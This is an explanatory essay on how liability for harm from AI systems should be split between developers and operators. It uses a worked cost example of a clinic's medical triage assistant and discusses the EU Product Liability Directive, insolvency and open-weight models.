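The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. A company that is liable for harm will take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Compensating victims matters too, but the main aim is to minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions.

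Suppose that without any precautions, the clinic's triage tool would injure two patients a year, at an average cost of EUR 100,000 each. The vendor could test the assistant on medical cases and add warnings, at a cost of EUR 10,000 a year for each clinic. This would prevent 40% of the harm. The clinic could pay nurses EUR 60,000 a year to check the results, which would prevent 80%. If the two measures work independently, the yearly costs are:

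| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | EUR 0 | EUR 200,000 | EUR 200,000 |
| Vendor only | EUR 10,000 | EUR 120,000 | EUR 130,000 |
| Clinic only | EUR 60,000 | EUR 40,000 | EUR 100,000 |
| Both | EUR 70,000 | EUR 24,000 | EUR 94,000 |

Neither company is clearly the cheapest avoider. The vendor prevents EUR 8 of harm for every euro it spends, and the clinic less than EUR 3. But the clinic can prevent twice as much harm in total, and the best result requires both to take precautions. If only the vendor were liable, the clinic would have little financial reason to pay the nurses. If only the clinic were liable, the vendor would have little reason to run the tests unless the clinic paid for them. The clinic would gain from paying, but it would first have to know that such tests were possible and how well they worked.

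Shared liability gives both the developer and the operator a reason to act. Kretschmer and colleagues recommend it for some AI systems, depending on how often the system changes and where problems in its data come from. Under their scheme, the developer of a number-plate reader should update it if a country redesigns its plates, while the operator should bear the risk of someone entering a car park with a fake plate. For systems that change constantly, such as chat assistants, they want both companies to be liable when people manipulate the data. But the scheme is about flaws in data and doesn't directly address a customer that uses a sound model for an unsuitable job.

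### When one company can't pay

The argument works only if the liable company has enough to lose. Suppose the clinic has no insurance and assets of only EUR 50,000. It can't lose more than that however many patients it injures, so it has no financial reason to spend EUR 60,000 on nurses. Making the clinic solely liable would then leave patients with less protection and less compensation.

The Product Liability Directive lets patients recover their full loss from the vendor if the assistant was defective. If liability were instead divided by fault, with two-thirds assigned to the clinic, the patient who lost EUR 300,000 could recover only EUR 100,000 from the vendor, plus whatever the clinic could still pay. Colorado's law divides fault but keeps existing rules on joint liability, so the result there would depend on other state law.

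When the clinic goes bankrupt, somebody else has to bear its share of the loss. Making the vendor pay may seem unfair, but the vendor can choose its customers or require them to carry insurance, and the patient can do neither. Compulsory insurance for clinics would be better, because insurers could insist on the nurses' checks. If victims can't get compensation because every liable company is insolvent, the directive allows but doesn't require member states to use compensation schemes.

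The case for making the developer pay is weaker for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor or correct the clinic's copy. Kretschmer and colleagues would therefore hold the deployer that adapts the model liable first. This makes sense for risks that the clinic creates, but the developer was the only company that could have tested the original model before release.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Many open-weight models may fall outside the exemption, because a licence with use restrictions may not fit recital 14's description of free software, and some developers release models for commercial reasons. If the exemption applies and the clinic is bankrupt, the patient may have nobody to sue.

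### The main objection to provider liability

Critics of provider liability fear that it would make general-purpose models more expensive and less useful. Kretschmer and colleagues warn that a heavy burden on developers would favour large companies, which can absorb legal risks more easily. Developers might also avoid areas where mistakes are costly, for example by blocking all medical questions.

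Defenders can reply that providers would be liable for defective products, not for every injury that involves their models. The directive also gives providers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, and it lets small software companies agree with a business customer that the customer won't seek repayment for a defective component. A large vendor can spread the cost across its subscribers. If claims come to EUR 5 million a year and the vendor has a million subscribers, that adds EUR 5 to each annual subscription.

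The reply is convincing when the assistant itself is at fault, because only the vendor can fix the problem for everyone. It is weaker when the danger comes from the customer's design. A vendor that can't see how customers use its assistant can't charge the risky ones more, so a company that uses it only to draft letters would help pay for the clinic's mistakes. Kretschmer and colleagues nevertheless want developers and deployers of constantly changing AI to share a duty to correct unlawful results quickly. They would not let developers pass that duty to customers by contract.
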